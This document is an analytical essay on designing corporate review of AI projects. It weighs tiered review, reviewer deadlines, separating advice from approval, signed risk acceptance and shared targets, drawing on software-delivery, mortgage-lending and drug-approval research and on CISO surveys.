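A board that approves most proposals may still be useful, because teams that expect hard questions may repair a weak proposal before the meeting or never submit it. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more successful changes, though those firms may have been better run in other ways too.

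Research on software teams is more critical. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme at Google Cloud, reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager slowed software delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. It thinks slow approval may even add risk, because teams that wait a long time bundle many changes into one large release, which is more likely to go wrong. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, likewise found no correlation between outside approval and the rate of failed changes.

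DORA's findings are correlations, and they concern routine software changes that engineers can often reverse in minutes, so they are a weaker guide to whether a bank should let an AI agent deal with customers. Still, they suggest how an AI council should divide the work. DORA recommends that colleagues and automated tests check individual changes, while the board handles business decisions such as how much risk to accept for an earlier launch. An AI council that tried to inspect 300 systems itself would do it badly and have little time left for those decisions.

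DORA also found that teams performed better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process stayed formal. This is some of the best support for publishing minimum requirements, which costs very little. *DevOps and CAB* (2023), an IT Revolution conference talk, describes how the restaurant chain Wendy's went further. Working with Google Cloud, Wendy's identified its change board as the main constraint on software delivery and greatly streamlined approvals. Participants in the project credit the new process with faster and better releases, but they are describing their own work.

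### A tiered review in numbers

Suppose a firm receives 300 requests at once and can fully review ten a week. If every request gets a full review, the last sponsor waits 30 weeks. Under a tiered review, 75% of the requests might qualify as low-risk. These 225 get a short check, and the other 75 get a full review. To test the sorting, the firm also fully reviews a random tenth of the low-risk requests, or about 23. The total is then 98 full reviews, which take about ten weeks.

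The sorting will sometimes be wrong. If 5% of the low-risk group is risky, about 11 risky projects enter the fast path. The sample catches about one of them, and the other ten launch after only a short check. A larger sample would catch more but bring back the queue.

| Share of low-risk requests that get a full review | Full reviews | Weeks | Risky projects caught, out of about 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
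| None | 75 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 98 | 10 | 1 |
| 25% | 131 | 13 | 3 |
| 50% | 188 | 19 | 6 |
| All | 300 | 30 | 11 |

Random sampling is a poor way to catch dangerous projects. It is better for estimating how often the sorting goes wrong, though a sample this small is unreliable even for that. The sample has almost a one in three chance of containing none of the 11, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the sorting works.

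Choosing projects to review by warning signs works better than choosing them at random. Suppose 45 of the 225 tools rated low-risk can change records or send messages outside the firm, and nine of the 11 risky projects are among them. Reviewing all 45 instead of the random sample would take about two weeks longer and catch nine risky projects rather than one. This method would miss any danger the firm hadn't thought of, so a few random checks are still worthwhile.

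In this example, the fast path saves the firm money unless the missed projects are very dangerous. When every project gets a full review, the 300 projects wait an average of 15 weeks, or 4,500 project-weeks in total. Tiering with a 10% random sample cuts this to about 500. If each week of waiting costs $1,000 per project, the firm saves about $4 million. If a full review would have prevented an expected loss of $100,000 on each of the ten missed projects, the fast path costs the firm $1 million. It would break even at an expected loss of $400,000 per missed project.

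The saving is even larger if requests keep arriving. If 15 arrive each week and the firm can review only ten, the backlog grows by five a week, and a temporary push won't clear it for long. With tiering and the 10% sample, those 15 requests need about five full reviews, which leaves reviewers time to do them properly.

### What a bank's mortgage approvals show

The best measurement of a tiered review comes from mortgage lending. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) examines about 75,000 applications to a large European bank that required a risk manager's approval only for the riskier ones. An earlier version (Berg, 2014) describes the process. Software rated each applicant and compared the loan with the home's value. Loan officers could approve "green" applications themselves. "Yellow" ones, about one in nine, went to a risk manager, who usually decided within a day or two. The bank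 automatically rejected the worst applications.

The cut-off between green and yellow works almost like an experiment, because loans just either side of it are similar. In one group of borrowers with similar ratings, 5.26% of the green loans defaulted within two years, against 1.77% of the yellow loans, which had looked riskier on paper. In May 2009 the bank began sending more types of application to risk managers. Defaults then fell sharply among those types but not among the others. Berg concludes that a risk manager's involvement cut defaults by more than half.

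The gain has to be weighed against the profit lost on rejected loans. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose that five of every 100 yellow loans would have defaulted without their review, and that 2.5% of the 80 they approve default, which is two loans. The 20 rejected applicants then include three who would have defaulted and 17 who would have repaid. On these figures, the review is profitable only if a default costs the bank almost six times what it earns on a sound loan. If incidents fall after a firm tightens its AI review, that benefit also has to be weighed against the profits the rejected projects would have made, which nobody can observe.

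The bank's risk managers also had more to learn from than people who review AI projects do. They saw thousands of similar loans, and the results were clear within two years. AI use cases differ much more from one another, and serious incidents are rare. The study is good evidence that a quick expert check can help when the firm reserves it for risky cases, but it can't show how much a CISO's review reduces AI incidents.

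Fast paths also encourage manipulation. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl) found that loan officers, who earn more for lending more, increasingly re-entered an applicant's details until the loan passed the cut-off. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. The published study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), used almost a quarter of a million applications and found that manipulation was widespread. Low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year, and the volume incentives cut the return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

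A sponsor who wants the fast path has a similar motive to describe an agent as an assistant or to leave a source of customer data off the form. Firms can reduce such misreporting by recording every version of the intake form. If the answers change from risky to safe without any change to the design, the request should get a full review.

### Separating advice from approval

Critics of early involvement worry that a reviewer who helped design a system can't judge it fairly. A firm can meet this objection by having the risk partner advise the team from the start and a second reviewer, who took no part in the design, decide whether the finished system meets the requirements.

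The mortgage bank shows that a reviewer can know a team well and still disagree with it. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, who could learn how far to trust that officer's account of a borrower. But the risk managers received a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many loans defaulted. Berg relates this to an economic theory that organisations can decide better when two people argue opposite sides, as lawyers do in court. Under a competing theory, people who feel controlled put in less effort, so a reviewer might make loan officers careless. The fall in defaults supports the first theory, at least for this bank.

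Splitting the jobs takes more staff and can bring back the late surprises that early advice was meant to prevent, such as when the risk partner approves a design in March and the second reviewer rejects it in September. The second reviewer should respect the partner's written advice unless the facts have changed or the system breaks a published requirement. Reviewers may go easy on a colleague's work, and internal audit can check for this by re-examining a few approvals each year.

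### Deadlines for reviewers

*Why an "all gas, no brakes" approach for AI use won't work*, an opinion article in Help Net Security, proposes service-level objectives for AI approvals, meaning agreed targets such as a response within ten days, so that requests don't go unanswered. The article reports no results, but drug regulators have worked to deadlines for decades, and their experience gives reason for caution.

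Harvard researchers studied drugs approved in the US since 1993, according to the trade publication MM+M. Of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Reviewers might have taken longer over the more doubtful drugs, which would explain part of the gap.

That explanation fits *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) less well. The study found that drug approvals worldwide surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved then had more adverse effects, including deaths. No formal rule required reviewers to finish by those dates, so they seem to have been trying to clear pending work. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about a fifth of a typical year's approvals came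 in December, and the researchers found no evidence that those drugs were harder to review.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a rushed drug regulator leans towards approval because everyone can see the number of drugs approved, while the harm appears later. As the earlier example of one-sided incentives showed, CISOs often have the opposite incentive, so a rushed CISO may refuse instead. A deadline could therefore lead to quicker decisions but more bad refusals.

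A review deadline needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. Automatic approval will let dangerous projects through when reviewers are overworked, while automatic refusal means the sponsor gains nothing from the deadline. It is better to pass the request to a named executive, who can grant more time or decide without the review. The clock should also stop while the reviewer waits for a vendor or the sponsor, so reviewers don't lose time to other people's delays.

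A reviewer whose appraisal depends on meeting deadlines has a reason to ask fewer questions, which weakens independence. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes two remedies that could help: spreading approvals more evenly over time, and giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second look before final approval. A firm could do the same with AI projects that reviewers approve in the last week of a quarter.

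### Tools that need no new approval

A firm can also remove requests from the queue by approving one tool for a range of everyday uses. In the newsletter *Governance is the Brakes (So You Can Drive Fast)*, Arthurs calls this a "paved road" and argues that employees will switch to the approved tool if it is faster and easier than the unapproved ones. Arthurs would approve summaries and translations in advance, require a human check for correspondence, and keep full review for decisions such as refusing an insurance claim. The newsletter has no data, and its claim that bans on unapproved tools never work is too strong. JPMorganChase's widely available internal assistant is a better example of this approach.

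This design deals with both long queues and shadow AI. It fails if the approved tool falls far behind what employees can get at home, or if the firm approves tasks without checking access. Even a tool that only summarises outside email is exposed to prompt injection. A fault in a shared tool can also affect everyone who uses it.

Control functions stay independent if they set the conditions for using a tool and someone else runs it. A security department that both runs the tool and judges its safety is reviewing its own work. It also loses track of individual uses, so it needs usage logs to notice when employees start relying on the tool for something riskier than anyone approved.

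### Signed risk acceptance and a chief AI risk officer

Some projects stall after the review because nobody will take responsibility for the remaining risk. A signed risk acceptance assigns that responsibility. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October 2026 that CISOs rarely own the business risk of deploying AI and must make sure leaders know who does (Poireault, 2026, *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators*).

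Requiring sponsors to sign for a risk achieves little if they sign whatever they are given. Tom Scholtz of Gartner told ITWeb that "not every business is ready for owner accountability". He suggests leaving more decisions to business teams that handle risk well and keeping stronger central controls over those that don't. A firm could apply this by limiting the loss each executive may accept, as it does for spending, and by making every acceptance expire after a year. Signed acceptance usually makes reviewers more independent, but a CISO who is tired of arguing may hand the sponsor the form too soon.

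Writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, the lawyer and consultant Charles Cresson Wood proposes a new executive, the chief AI risk officer, who would report through the risk, compliance or legal department. Wood argues that many firms expect a chief AI officer both to promote AI and to manage its dangers, and that nobody should hold two conflicting jobs.

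The conflict is real at some large companies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that chief AI officers most often lead AI governance at the very largest companies, though this finding is based on answers from only 73 CISOs. At companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue, the chief information officer most often led AI governance, at 38%, and that executive usually has to deliver the technology as well.

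Wood is less convincing on the damage this conflict does. Wood calls it a likely contributor to the failure of about 85% of AI projects but doesn't compare firms that separate the roles with firms that combine them. Wood also sells books of model AI policies. An expert in AI risk could shorten reviews that drag on because nobody understands the technology. At the insurer where six executives already claimed responsibility for AI agents, adding a seventh might have made matters worse. The post strengthens independence more than any other design here, but the officer would gain nothing from a launch and might become the most cautious reviewer. The firm would first need to decide whether the officer can refuse a project or only advise.

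### Shared performance targets

Judging sponsors and reviewers on the same results gives reviewers something to gain from an approval, but it can also destroy the disagreement that makes a review useful. As the earlier incentive example showed, a CISO who shares the launch bonus takes on the sponsor's bias. The mortgage bank did well while its loan officers and risk managers had opposing goals.

The bank's risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain fraction of applications, which kept them from refusing everything. A target like that suits thousands of similar mortgages, but not 20 very different AI projects a year. If six of the 20 were dangerous, a CISO held to an 80% approval rate would have to approve 16 projects, including at least two of the dangerous ones.

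It is safer for reviewers and project sponsors to share targets for the review process than targets for revenue. Both could answer for how long a complete request takes to get a decision and how many serious problems are found only after launch. Each measure limits abuse of the other, since approving projects carelessly to shorten the queue would raise the number of late problems. The sponsor would also share the blame for an incident, which a launch bonus alone doesn't achieve. Because serious incidents are rare, a firm should also count smaller faults, and someone other than the sponsor or reviewer should do the counting.

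### What surveys of AI programmes add

There is less direct evidence on AI reviews than on loans or software. In 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* that organisations were still trying out ways to manage AI risk, "but they are not proven to be effective". Later surveys have mostly recorded opinions and adoption rather than the results of any one design.

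The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, found that 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. Google, which sells AI agents, commissioned the survey. Firms may also write full policies because they have begun using agents, but the result at least shows that detailed rules and early adoption can go together.

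*CISO Perspectives on AI Risk*, an industry report from IANS and Artico Search, attracted attention in August 2026 for what it seemed to show about leadership. It draws on answers from 113 chief information security officers (CISOs) in April and May 2026, according to *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding* (Naidu, 2026). *AI risk is not just a technology problem* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same survey, claims in its full headline that leadership "matters more than controls".

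*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at an average of 3.7 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. Confidence about the next two years followed a different pattern.

| What CISOs said about their organisation | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
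| Ownership of AI governance is clear | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

Controls were associated with lower perceived risk today and leadership with confidence about the future, so these figures don't show that leadership matters more than controls. The title of IANS's *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026) also overstates the findings, because the survey measured how much risk CISOs thought they faced, not how many incidents they had or how fast they approved projects. Optimistic CISOs may also view their chief executives more favorably. If each group had about 50 people, the 32-point gap on leadership could be off by about 18 points either way.

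Still, clear ownership and enough staff could plausibly shorten the queue. They also take money or political effort, which may be why firms prefer to write policies. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of CISOs have a dedicated AI policy and that 71% have done no security testing of their AI systems. A firm in both groups could publish minimum requirements and open a fast path, but it would have no test results to show whether the systems on that path were safe.
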